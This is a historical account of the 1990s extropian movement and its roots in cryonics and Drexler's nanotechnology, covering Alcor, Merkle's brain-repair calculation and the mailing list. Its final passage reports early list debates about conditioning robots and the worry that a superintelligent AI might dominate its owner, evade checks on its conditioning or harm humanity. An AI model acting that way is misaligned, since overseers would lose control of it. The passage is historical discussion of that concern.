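# The extropian movement and 1990s transhumanist futurology

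## Who the extropians were and what they hoped for

The extropians were a small movement, centred on California, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death, scarcity and the limits of human intelligence. Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in Los Angeles, launched the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew up around it. The movement also ran an e-mail list, where several people who later shaped the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) tried out early ideas before the institute closed in 2006.

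*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, described a Sunday afternoon with some extropians in Tim Freeman's apartment in Culver City, Los Angeles. A young man who went by the name of Jay Prime Positive said that once he had moved his mind into a computer, he would like several bodies, at least one of them female, and several copies of himself to go with them. To say goodbye, he tried his own version of the extropian handshake, which ends in a leap towards the stars, but the ceiling was too low. A woman who made props for science-fiction films said a car crash had led her to sign up for cryonics, the storage of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The institute was short of money, and the group discussed a book, some courses in future studies and a cable news programme about scientific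 advances.

McClellan put the movement at about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people reading the e-mail list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. The reference work *alt.culture*, which Troyan (1997) quoted to the list, gave fewer than 500 members and called the group a "mini-cult". In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) wrote that the list and its offshoots drew thousands of subscribers over a decade, and that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one. He cites a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male and more than half were under thirty. All these numbers are rough. When someone asked in 1998 how many transhumanists there were, a subscriber whom Prengel (1998) quoted replied that any figure would have to rely on self-description.

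### The ideas

Extropianism was one version of transhumanism, the wider view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, gave the word two readings. As "trans-humanism", it keeps the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress. As "transhuman-ism", it goes beyond the older humanists, who relied on education and culture to improve people, by also seeking to change the body and brain. People who changed themselves enough would become posthuman. Posthumans would be descended from or made by humans, have abilities far beyond any present person's, and not age biologically. They would not be perfect, and according to the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, they would have greater potential for bad as well as for good.

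The name came from Bell. Writing to the list under his pen name, Morrow (1996) recalled in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?* that on 10 January 1988 he was filling his journal with physics equations in which he had replaced grams with bits, the unit of information. If density is grams per cubic metre, he reasoned, then resolution might be bits per cubic metre. By the next day he had reached entropy, and from there its opposite. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it tends to rise in an isolated system, so in the very long run everything winds down. More adopted Bell's word partly for its "implication of anti-entropic ideals", as he put it in a draft that a young subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), quoted on the list.

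Extropy is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Nobody can calculate it, but the extropians did not make this clear at first. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) still defined it as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality" and several other desirable qualities. The institute later conceded in its FAQ that older definitions may have misled people. It added that extropy could not simply be entropy with the sign reversed, because life on Earth depends on the sun, which produces entropy as it burns.

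The most ambitious route to a posthuman condition was uploading, which Jay Prime Positive had in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by putting thin slices of it under powerful microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, and add a computational model of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the resulting model, and the mind would continue as software, in a robot body or a virtual world.

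Whether an upload would be the same person as the original is more a philosophical question than an engineering one, and More wrote his doctorate on personal identity. By his account, most transhumanists are functionalists of some kind. They hold that a belief or desire is defined by its causes and effects, so anything that plays the same causal role counts as that belief or desire, whether or not it is made of neurons. Bostrom was more guarded and noted that transhumanists disagreed about whether an upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

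Computers might also produce minds that had never been human. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Bostrom reprints the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that such minds would arrive quickly if they arrived at all. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Extropians connected this with the singularity, a predicted time when machines smarter than people speed up change beyond what people can foresee. Not all extropians believed in it, and in 1996, More attributed the expectation only to "some of us".

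Their politics was mostly libertarian. Libertarians want the state to be small, or in the stricter versions absent, and hold that people should be free to do as they choose with their bodies and property so long as they respect the rights of others. This suited a movement that wanted to experiment with unapproved drugs and brain implants, but the extropians also drew on a theory of spontaneous order, which is order that arises from many independent choices, as in a market, without a central plan. Max More saw it in biological evolution, in ecosystems and in the workings of the brain. He argued that prices in an economy carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no committee of experts can replace the market. When McClellan raised the environment, More went as far as proposing private ownership of the oceans and the air, so that nobody could pollute them without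 paying.

Hughes criticised this outlook and wanted transhumanists to accept government, so his account should be read with some care. But his figures came from the extropians' own community polls. In early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, even though More had softened his principles by then.

### From 1988 to 2006

The first issue of *Extropy* came out in August or September 1988 with a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website. The e-mail list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute's founding date is uncertain. Bostrom and Hughes both give 1992, while *Next Steps*, the institute's closing letter, gives 1990. The institute held its first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, and its *Extro Conferences* page lists four more between 1995 and 2001. In early 1998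 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to include transhumanists of all political views and win the subject some academic respect. Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In 2006 the Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close the institute, declaring its mission "essentially completed". A successor to the e-mail list continued after the closure.

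### Adherents, correspondents and admired authors

Not everyone in that outline was an extropian, and later accounts have applied the word loosely to groups with quite different relations to the movement.

Extropians in the proper sense accepted the Extropian Principles, More's periodically revised statement of the movement's values. But when More posted the principles to the list in July 1996, he introduced them as attitudes that people calling themselves extropians held in common "to various degrees".

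People could write on the list without making such a commitment, so a post there does not by itself show that its writer was an extropian. The welcome message that McFadzean (1996), the list's manager, reposted that October states that "not all list subscribers wish to apply a label to themselves". But the same message warned newcomers that arguments for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, would probably be refuted and then ignored. By May 1998, however, More (1998) was opening the main list to "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike" and planning a separate one for paying members. Looking back, Bostrom described the list and conferences as a gathering place for people who liked futuristic ideas but "were not necessarily joiners". The programmer Hal Finney clearly was a joiner, since the welcome message quotes him at length on what "we" extropians believe.

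The people whom extropians read and invited to speak were not necessarily extropians themselves. More's 1996 reading list includes the biologist Richard Dawkins, the novelist Ayn Rand, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Stephen Covey, author of *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. More warned that inclusion did not imply an author's full agreement with the principles. Covey is unlikely to be mistaken for an extropian, but a scientist who worked closer to the subject might be. *Extropy Institute information* (More 1997) reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote address at the second conference in June 1995. The invitation is good evidence that extropians admired Minsky, but it does not establish that he accepted their principles or wrote on their mailing list.

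Yet *a double feature on the extropians*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Minsky and Drexler as "prominent members" alongside Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Wikipedia's list of "notable members", which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces, adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Such lists make the movement look larger and grander than the group that met in Freeman's living room. Some people did belong to more than one group, which adds to the confusion. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, appears on the reading list, wrote for the magazine, gave the keynote at the first conference and, according to Hughes, sat on the institute's board.

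### What survives

The magazine is well preserved. Reboil's wiki index of *Extropy* lists 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. A volunteer who posts as Deku-shrub pieced together most of them, and the Internet Archive has scans, including one of issue 10 from December 2020. Press reports such as McClellan's give dates, describe some of the people involved and roughly estimate their number, though journalists tend to choose colourful figures like Jay Prime Positive over quieter ones. The participants' own histories came later and contain slips. In 2013, More dated Extro 1 to 1995, but three pages later wrote that the conferences began in 1994.

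The richest source is the extropians' mailing list, but its public archive starts only in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. The interactive version of the archive covers about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and an update has since added the successor list.

Almost no record survives of the list's first five years, when it was private. Harvey Newstrom, a subscriber quoted in Yudkowsky (1999), remembered that only paying members could join and that they were banned from copying messages to outsiders. The members-only rule is hard to reconcile with McClellan's figure of 500 readers in addition to the paying members, unless the rule had lapsed by 1995. In *History/archive of list*, Freeman (1996), who shares a name with the host in Culver City, explained that a public archive would require permission from a great many people, and concluded that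 anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". A day later, More (1996) told a subscriber that no archive existed for those years.

That may not have been quite right. In June 1999 Yudkowsky heard that nobody had kept the early messages, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992" and believed at least a couple of other people did too. Perhaps More had meant in 1996 only that there was no public archive. No public copy appears to have followed, but fragments survive elsewhere because people forwarded them. Wilson (1994) sent a page of the list's weekly statistics to the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list about cryptography, to tease a man called Tim about how quiet things had become since he left. The archive that opened two years later does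 not include anything Tim posted before leaving.

To show that one subscriber took an idea from another, a historian needs a dated message and some sign that the second person read it, and for 1991 to mid-1996 outsiders usually have neither. A message from August 1996 that looks like the first statement of an idea may repeat many earlier ones. *A double feature on the extropians* expresses surprise at how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996, but the readable record only begins that year. Axios (2025), in *The Future Is Extropian*, traces Bitcoin, rationalism, AI research and the study of existential risk to a single extropian lineage. Where that account depends on the early list, the evidence for it is the magazine, stray forwarded messages and what people remember thirty years later. The history of AI risk is better documented, since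 Yudkowsky and Bostrom made most of their arguments about it after July 1996. It is much harder to trace what they absorbed from older subscribers, who had been talking since 1991.

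## Cryonics and nanotechnology: the groups the movement grew from, 1962 to the 1990s

Max More was a cryonicist before he was an extropian, and cryonics was a quarter of a century old when he and Bell launched their magazine. Cryonics began with Robert Ettinger, a university physics instructor who grew up reading pulp science fiction. In one story from 1931, a professor has his corpse sent into orbit, and forty million years later a race of cyborgs moves his brain into a robot body. Ettinger thought something similar might be practical. He self-published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday published it two years later, after Isaac Asimov had approved the science.

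### Ettinger's wager

Ettinger's argument, as bheater quotes it in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, joins "one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The fact is that decay all but stops at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, so a corpse can be preserved for centuries. The assumption is that medicine, if civilisation lasts, will eventually be able to repair almost any damage to the body, including the disease that killed the patient, the effects of old age and the injury done by the freezing itself. If both premises are true, people who bury their dead are giving up on patients whom later doctors could have saved.

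Readers did not have to be sure of the assumption, because Ettinger also presented freezing as a bet. The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations*, explains the bet using game theory. A frozen person lives again if medicine succeeds and otherwise stays dead, as a buried person would in either case. Freezing is therefore a "weakly dominant" choice, meaning that it never turns out worse than burial and may turn out far better.

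This leaves out the price, which Story puts at $80,000 or more, usually paid through life insurance. A buyer therefore has to ask whether p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of revival, V is the value of the life that would follow and C is the cost. Ettinger argued that V is so large that even a small p is enough. But if V is large enough, the same reasoning would justify paying for almost any procedure that somebody said might work. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, and it doesn't help with the hard question of whether p is more than negligible.

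Story has two objections that apply even if freezing is free. First, the people who revive a patient might keep them alive for painful research, or upload their mind and run it at 10,000 times normal speed in a virtual world they cannot leave, where 50 years of tedium would feel like 500,000. Ettinger had told doubters that anyone who disliked the future could commit suicide or go back into the freezer, but a captive could do neither. Second, Story argues that waking in the distant future would change people's tastes and goals so much that they cannot judge beforehand whether it would be good for them. Someone from 400 BCE could not have said whether they would like living in the United States today. These objections refute the claim that cryonics is a bet without risk, though Story accepts that it might still be a risky bet worth taking.

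### The thawed bodies, and Alcor

The wager also depends on someone continuing to replace the liquid nitrogen as it boils away. In the early years, the people responsible for this often stopped. R. Michael Perry (1992), who has long worked for Alcor, reconstructed what happened from records and conversations with most of those involved.

Robert Nelson, a former television repairman who ran the Cryonics Society of California, froze a psychology professor, James Bedford, in January 1967. Bedford's body survived because his relatives took it away. Nelson kept his next three patients on dry ice at a mortuary until the mortician grew uneasy. In March 1969 Nelson and the mortician cut open a capsule that already held one body, spent most of a night fitting the other three inside, and had a welder reseal it. The capsule went into an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. The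 relatives had stopped paying, and by about the end of 1971 Nelson had apparently let all four bodies thaw. Another capsule, containing three bodies, including an eight-year-old girl's, failed in about 1974. Nelson's last two patients thawed in 1979, bringing the number of bodies lost at Chatsworth to nine. Some of the families sued, and the court found Nelson liable for fraud.

Perry counts 17 documented freezings up to 1973, of which only Bedford's has lasted. Money was usually the problem, because the organisations relied on relatives who had no plans to be frozen themselves. One exception was in New Jersey, where a policeman tended a vault that held his wife and another woman, but the capsule broke down repeatedly. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who helped remove the remains in 1980, said the two had lost their chances "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense". Perry concluded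 that only people who had arranged their own freezing should be in charge of anyone else's.

Fred and Linda Chamberlain, a married couple, founded Alcor, the organisation most extropians came to use. Fred was an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They had left Nelson's society in 1971 because it was secretive and slow to adopt better equipment, and they started Alcor early in 1972, somewhat hurriedly because Fred's father was frail. In their *History* (Chamberlain and Chamberlain, 2004) they recall that a shared interest in Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, had helped bring them together. They found most of their early recruits through the Free Enterprise Institute, a school run by the libertarian lecturer Andrew Galambos, so cryonics in southern California had libertarian connections about fifteen years before *Extropy*. Cryonicists there also had practical reasons to distrust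 the state, since the California Department of Health Services had been trying to shut cryonics down since 1981.

In June 1989 Alcor had 131 "suspension members", who had arranged for Alcor to freeze them, along with 245 associate members and 12 people already frozen, according to its magazine, *Cryonics* (1989). By August 1991 it had 242 suspension members, 515 associates and 17 frozen (*Cryonics*, 1991). Suspension membership had grown by about a third a year, but Alcor was still spending about $34,000 a month on operations and legal costs while taking in about $20,000.

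Alcor could keep its patients frozen, but nobody could repair the damage that freezing caused. When tissue freezes slowly, ice forms first between the cells. Salts and other dissolved chemicals become concentrated in the remaining liquid, which draws water out of the cells and shrinks them. Protective chemicals such as glycerol reduce the amount of ice but are harmful in high doses. In *Postmortem Examination of Three Cryonic Suspension Patients* (Darwin, 1984), Mike Darwin also reported fractures in the thawed bodies of all three patients, whose heads Alcor had kept. Many of the fractures ran through vital organs.

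### Drexler's assemblers

Ettinger had asked his readers to trust that future medicine would cope with all this. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described the kind of machine that might do it.

Drexler proposed the assembler, a device like an industrial robot but small enough to handle single molecules. It would hold reactive molecules in position to control exactly where a chemical reaction takes place. Living cells contain something similar, the ribosome, which reads a strand of messenger RNA and adds amino acids one at a time to build a protein. Drexler wanted a machine that could follow instructions in the same way but build a far wider range of things, including more assemblers. He imagined arms about 100 nanometres long, which would make the whole device much larger than a ribosome and much smaller than a bacterium.

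Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in solution and let them collide at random. Ralph Merkle (1994), a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, compared this to shaking the parts of a radio in a box and taking out an assembled radio. To join two molecules, an assembler would instead use a tool whose tip attracts hydrogen very strongly to pull one particular hydrogen atom off each. Each molecule would then have a dangling bond, and the two would join when the assembler held these bonds face to face. The assembler would work in a vacuum so that the tip would have nothing else to react with.

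Drexler proposed applying the same abilities to medicine through cell-repair machines. Machines about the size of bacteria or viruses would travel through tissue and enter cells. They would identify molecules by touch, compare the structures they found with descriptions of healthy ones, and take apart or rebuild whatever was wrong. Small computers on board would guide them, and larger computers nearby would coordinate the work. Drexler devoted a chapter of the book to preserving patients until such machines existed. Cryonicists had been relying on an unknown future cure for ice damage, and his proposal gave them a specific way it might be repaired. The machines would move atoms, and the problem, as Merkle put it, was that "the atoms in a frozen brain are in the wrong places".

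### Merkle's calculation

Merkle tried to find out how large a job that would be. His paper *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* first appeared in *Cryonics* in October 1989, and he revised it for publication there in 1994.

Merkle began with a definition of death that would not change with each advance in medicine. People are dead in the "information-theoretic" sense only when the structures that hold their memories and personality are so disrupted that nobody could restore them, even in principle. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but its files may survive on the disk. Cremation leaves nothing to recover. He therefore wanted to know whether the most powerful repair technology that physics allows could repair a frozen brain, however long that technology took to arrive.

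He assumed that repair machines would have to deal individually with every protein and every lipid, the type of fatty molecule that forms cell membranes, but could handle water in bulk. He based the time per protein on the speed of a ribosome, which builds a typical protein in about ten seconds, and multiplied it by ten to allow for examining the molecule, repairing it and moving it to the right place. A typical lipid weighs a hundredth as much as a protein, so he allowed it a hundredth of the time.

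| | Number in the brain | Seconds of work on each | Machine-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 100 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Lipids | 2 × 10²³ | 1 | 2 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 3.2 × 10²³ |

If the repair can take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, it needs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines. Merkle estimated that each machine would weigh between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ atomic mass units, so together they would weigh between 5 and 53 grams, at most about 4 per cent of the weight of the brain. Even if the estimate were far too low and the repair needed 530 kilograms of machines, they could work outside the head, though they would no longer fit inside it.

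Merkle examined that arrangement most closely. Machines would split the frozen brain into smaller and smaller pieces and record the type, position and orientation of each molecule. Computers would use the record to work out what the healthy brain had looked like. Other machines would then build it, using the original molecules if the patient wanted them. Merkle estimated that cheap solar energy could power enough computing to give every cube of brain five thousandths of a millimetre across the equivalent of three years of one human analyst's full attention.

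He did not expect anyone to repair a brain this way. He called his method "exploratory engineering", reasoning that if a crude scheme that relies only on known physics would work, better ones probably will too. The calculations show that the number of molecules in a brain would not prevent such machines from repairing it in a reasonable time. But the calculations assume that the machines are possible and that the frozen brain still contains the information the computers would need.

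### Cold chemistry, lost information and Smalley's fingers

The cryobiologist Gregory Fahy (1991) attacked Merkle's paper in *Molecular Repair of the Brain: A Scientific Critique*. The Chamberlains remembered him from the 1970s as a promising young cryonicist, so he was hardly a hostile outsider. He objected that ordinary chemical reactions draw on heat already present in the molecules, and that there is not enough of it at liquid-nitrogen temperature, where Merkle wanted to work on the frozen brain. The machines would have to force molecules together or tear them apart mechanically, without losing their grip. Fahy also denied that the speed of a ribosome in a warm, wet cell is any guide to the speed of a machine at −196 °C. Finally, he complained that Merkle called for computers to remove the cracks but never explained how they would do so, or how to put a brain back together.

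Merkle replied that highly reactive molecules need almost no heat, which is why he had chosen them for his tools, and that electrostatic motors work at any temperature. He said cracks were no obstacle because the computers would correct them in the record before anybody built anything. In theory, this answers much of the objection about chemistry, but it does less to answer the complaint about reassembly, the part of the paper that Merkle admitted he had not written. He offered several possible methods, including growing a new brain under computer control. His main argument was that people must be able to build brains because nature already does, but natural brains grow from a single cell in warm conditions and are not assembled in the cold.

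Whether the information survives at all is a separate question. Merkle cited an estimate that a person's long-term memory holds only about 10⁹ bits, while the brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That would leave about a million synapses for each bit, so every memory might still be readable after much damage. But the estimate excluded skills such as riding a bicycle, and having many synapses per bit does not prove that they hold spare copies. Fahy added that tissue that has stopped functioning has usually suffered structural damage too. Merkle said only that the evidence supported, but did not prove, the view that the information lasts for at least a few hours after blood stops flowing.

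Preservation has improved since then. Cryonics organisations now try to vitrify the brain by replacing enough of its water with protective chemicals that it sets like glass, with little or no ice. Merkle had also suggested fixing tissue with glutaraldehyde before cooling it. Robert McIntyre and Fahy later combined the two methods, and in 2018 a team led by McIntyre won a Brain Preservation Foundation prize for preserving a pig's brain well enough for researchers to trace its connections. Glutaraldehyde locks the proteins together, so no present technique could restart such a brain, but the method preserves a record of the person in the hope that somebody will be able to use it.

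The outlook is less clear for people frozen by the older methods. Carrie Radomski has compared cryonics to recovering text from the carbonised Herculaneum scrolls, which nobody could open but researchers have begun to read with scanners and AI. Mike Darwin, in *Decompacting Identity* (2026), accepts part of the comparison but thinks it has serious limits, which matter most for patients who were frozen instead of vitrified.

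Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, made the best-known attack on assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that a machine controlling a reaction would need arms to hold every atom around it, and that there would be no room for them because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He said the fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to an arm would not always come off. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers and would bring whole reactive molecules together, as ribosomes and enzymes do. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make most of the materials Drexler had promised. Drexler said his machines would work without water.

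Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's proposal, which did not include them. His broader doubt, whether reactions without water can be both varied and reliable enough, is harder to answer with calculations. In 2005 Bostrom wrote that he knew of no published critique that had found a significant flaw in Drexler's work, but he conceded that the difficulty of building such machines was very hard to judge in advance. By then governments and companies were spending billions of dollars on "nanotechnology", most of it on new materials and very little on assemblers. In 2024 Story still described the technology for revival as highly speculative. Nobody has yet announced a general-purpose assembler or revived a cryonics patient. The plans have become more detailed, however, and in 2022 *Cryonics* gave much of an issue to Robert Freitas's scheme for reviving patients with medical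 nanomachines.

### Replicators and the Foresight Institute

*Engines of Creation* also warned of catastrophe. Assemblers would be cheap because they could build more assemblers, but the same ability could make them dangerous. In Drexler's example, a replicator copies itself in a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes. The number doubles each time, so after ten hours there are more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. A replicator that was tough enough and could feed on almost anything might outcompete natural bacteria and consume the living world within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem, and Bill Joy's warning in 2000 brought it to a much wider public.

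Drexler was at least as worried about deliberate misuse as about accidents. A state that got assemblers first could quickly build weapons in overwhelming numbers. If machines did all the work, a government might no longer need its people and could get rid of them. But he did not think a ban would help, because anyone who ignored it would face no competition. He wanted cautious democracies to stay ahead, confine early experiments to sealed laboratories, and build defences that could stop dangerous replicators before they spread. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix played down the risk of an accident, arguing that factories could make things at the molecular scale without any free-roaming replicators. A runaway replicator was therefore unlikely to appear unless somebody deliberately designed it, but the danger of hostile use remained.

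Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from one that destroyed everything, so on this argument the preparation had to come before the technology. In 1986, the year the book came out, Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute for this purpose. The institute tried to prepare the public for molecular nanotechnology and also sponsored research conferences that might bring it closer. Its founders saw no conflict between the two, because they thought the technology was coming anyway and wanted responsible people to develop it.

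### Shared members and a stake in the future

The cryonicists, nanotechnologists and extropians were largely the same people. In March 1989, Merkle and Keith Henson, a co-founder of a space settlement society, went to a convention of Californian coroners to argue for cryonics. That May, Henson and other Alcor members promoted cryonics and nanotechnology at a space conference in Chicago, with help from Jim Bennett of the Foresight Institute. *Cryonics* reported on both events in the same issue.

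More had helped start a British cryonics group, Mizar, in 1986, before he left for California. It became Alcor's British branch, and by 1991 it was struggling to keep its building, which the bank had failed to sell only because the property market was so poor. By then More was writing for the American magazine *Cryonics*, whose March 1991 issue lists his column, "Immortalist Philosophy", just above Henson's on future technology. In turn, the proceedings of the extropian conference Extro 1 included Merkle's *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Merkle, 1994). More ran Alcor for most of the 2010s, and in 2020 he and Merkle were both on the editorial board of *Cryonics*.

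Some of the movement's best-known figures are now Alcor patients. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary taught about "transhumans" long before the extropians appeared, and changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died of cancer in July 2000, and Alcor vitrified him. Hal Finney, the programmer quoted in the list's welcome message, died in August 2014 after five years with motor neurone disease, and Alcor preserved him too.

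People who expect to be revived have an unusual interest in what happens after their deaths. Merkle thought the necessary technology might take a few centuries. Until then, civilisation would have to survive and somebody would have to keep supplying the nitrogen, and then somebody would have to want to revive the patients. In 1989 Perry listed seven such social conditions, including that revival be cheap enough. Linda Chamberlain's answer was Lifepact, an organisation whose members promised to revive one another. But no contract could protect them from a war or a runaway replicator in 2080, in which a cryonicist who had died in 1990 might lose as much as anyone then alive. Story cites two philosophers, Gustafsson and Kosonen, who take this reasoning further. They argue that if technology might let people live for an extremely long time, self-interest gives people strong reason to care mostly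 about how their actions affect the far future.

Some cryonicists were less sure that the far future would be different. Thomas Donaldson wanted to be frozen, but in the same June 1989 issue of *Cryonics* he made fun of prophets who promised that the millennium would follow the next technological revolution, whether in nuclear power, artificial intelligence or nanotechnology.

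## The magazine, the institute and the mailing list, 1988 to 1996

Max More, then named Max O'Connor, left Oxford for Los Angeles to study for a doctorate in philosophy. In England he had struggled to find anyone who would talk about the things that interested him. "They thought I was too weird," he told McClellan. At the University of Southern California he met Tom Bell, who did not find him too weird, and in 1988 they published the first fifty copies of *Extropy*.

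### The magazine

At first the editors wrote most of *Extropy*. According to its index, they contributed to eight of the ten items in issue 4. O'Connor wrote "In Praise of the Devil" and "What's Wrong With Death?", and Bell wrote "Why Monogamy?" and "Efficient Aesthetics". Another writer, Simon Levy, began a seven-part course on neural networks that ran until issue 13. Deku-shrub records that the magazine's early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", after Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress that rapid change causes. The subtitle later became "Journal of Transhumanist Thought".

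By issue 10, in early 1993, *Extropy* ran to nearly fifty pages and had better-known authors. The catalogue entry in Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists the contents in order. Hans Moravec opened with "Pigs in Cyberspace", followed by Hal Finney with seven pages on electronic cash and More with ten on transforming oneself through technology. The issue also included an interview with Mark Miller of Xanadu, an early project for worldwide hypertext, and an article by J. Storrs Hall on computers built with nanotechnology. The reviews covered Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a biography of the physicist Richard Feynman and two books about Ayn Rand, and the last page advertised T-shirts and tapes.

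Issue 16, the second to last, looked more like a technology magazine, with short pieces on DNA computers and brain imaging. It also included the second part of a feature on the hormone melatonin, with the promise "Dreams like you've never dreamed". Other articles in the issue were Nick Szabo's "Smart Contracts", about agreements that software enforces, and a piece by the economist Julian Simon, who denied that the world was running out of resources.

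*The Extropian Creed* reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. McClellan counted only about 360 members in 1995, but readers could subscribe without becoming members. In 1996 three issues cost $13 and membership of the institute cost $40. The printed run stopped at issue 17 because More planned to put issue 18 on the web in July 1997.

### New names, a handshake and an institute

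Judging by the bylines, O'Connor took the name More between issues 5 and 6. Hughes quotes him explaining that he wanted "always to improve, never to be static". Others also adopted new names. Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow, and *The Subculture*, an account of the early movement, mentions an MP-Infinity and a Skye D'Aureous. By issue 12 the writer of the neural-network course was signing himself Simon! D. Levy. The list's software had its own calendar, in which 1993 was 373 P.N.O. The count apparently began in 1620, when Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*.

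More invented the handshake that Jay Prime Positive attempted under a low ceiling, according to Finney, who is quoted in *extropians "handshake"* (Graps, 2001). Finney thought it was meant to help make extropianism a supportive community, which e-mail did badly. Morrow explained the technique to the list in 2001. The two people call "Forward!" as their palms meet, "Upward!" as their hands rise and "Outward!" as they let go, and they must keep their thumbs on the outside. He called it very silly. He also recalled that some members had wanted to add "Earn Fun" to More's five principles. More replied that he still did the handshake.

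*The Subculture* dates the Extropy Institute's founding to 1990 and names the futurist FM-2030 as a third founder. The magazine supports the other date, 1992, at least for the public launch, because issue 9, published shortly before the early 1993 issue, included an article called "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches". More and Bell may have set up the institute on paper two years before they announced it.

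The Extropy Institute was a non-profit educational body with a board of directors and More as president. Members received a newsletter, *Exponent*, and discounts on conferences. The leaflet that More posted in 1997 also advertised "inside information on the progress of Extropian ideas" to members. The conferences were the institute's most public activity, and it kept a record of their programmes.

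| Conference | Date and place | Keynote speaker and title | Another session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 30 April–1 May 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec, "The Age of Robots" | Romana Machado, "Five Things You Can Do to Fight Entropy Now" |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky, "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist" | Tom Bell on the legal protection of virtual environments |
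| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler, "How to be Cautious and Conservative" | A panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity |
| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999, Berkeley | Max More, "Utopias, Dystopias, and Extropy" | A panel called "Who Owns Your Genes?" |
| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil, "The Singularity Is Near" | A panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Eliezer Yudkowsky |

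At the first conference, Extro 1, Max More argued for pancritical rationalism, the view that people should hold every belief open to criticism, including pancritical rationalism itself. He then joined a panel on how to stop extropianism from becoming a dogma. The institute's page says the conference began on 20 April, which is probably a mistake.

### How the list worked

Members met at a conference every year or two, but they could argue by e-mail every day. In 1993 subscribers sent their messages to an address at MIT, and a program copied them to everyone else, either singly or in a daily bundle. The bundle for 27 July 1993, *Extropians Digest* (1993), survives. Its header carries More's university address, so it may well come from the private archive he mentioned to Yudkowsky in 1999. In it, subscribers discuss software piracy, whether the novelist William Gibson was a "statist", and whether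 a computer could understand Chinese.

Subscribers also discussed how to control robots. Moravec had suggested that builders could condition a robot to enjoy whatever they wanted it to do. A subscriber called fnerd thought the simplest version would be a pleasure button for the owner to press. But fnerd objected that if the robot were much more intelligent than its owner, the owner would become a small part of a system that the robot dominated. Moravec answered that there would be no button, and that the robot would feel good when a program inside it judged that its owner was happy.

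Three years before the public archive begins, Peter McCluskey wrote from a computer science address at Brown University that this might work if people designed an AI piece by piece. But he expected the first AIs to be neural networks or uploads. He thought uploads would refuse to be slaves, and he could not think how anyone would check that a neural network's conditioning had worked as intended. His greatest worry about the future was that an AI might harm humanity, through hostility or "the indifference we show to ants", before he and his friends could upload.

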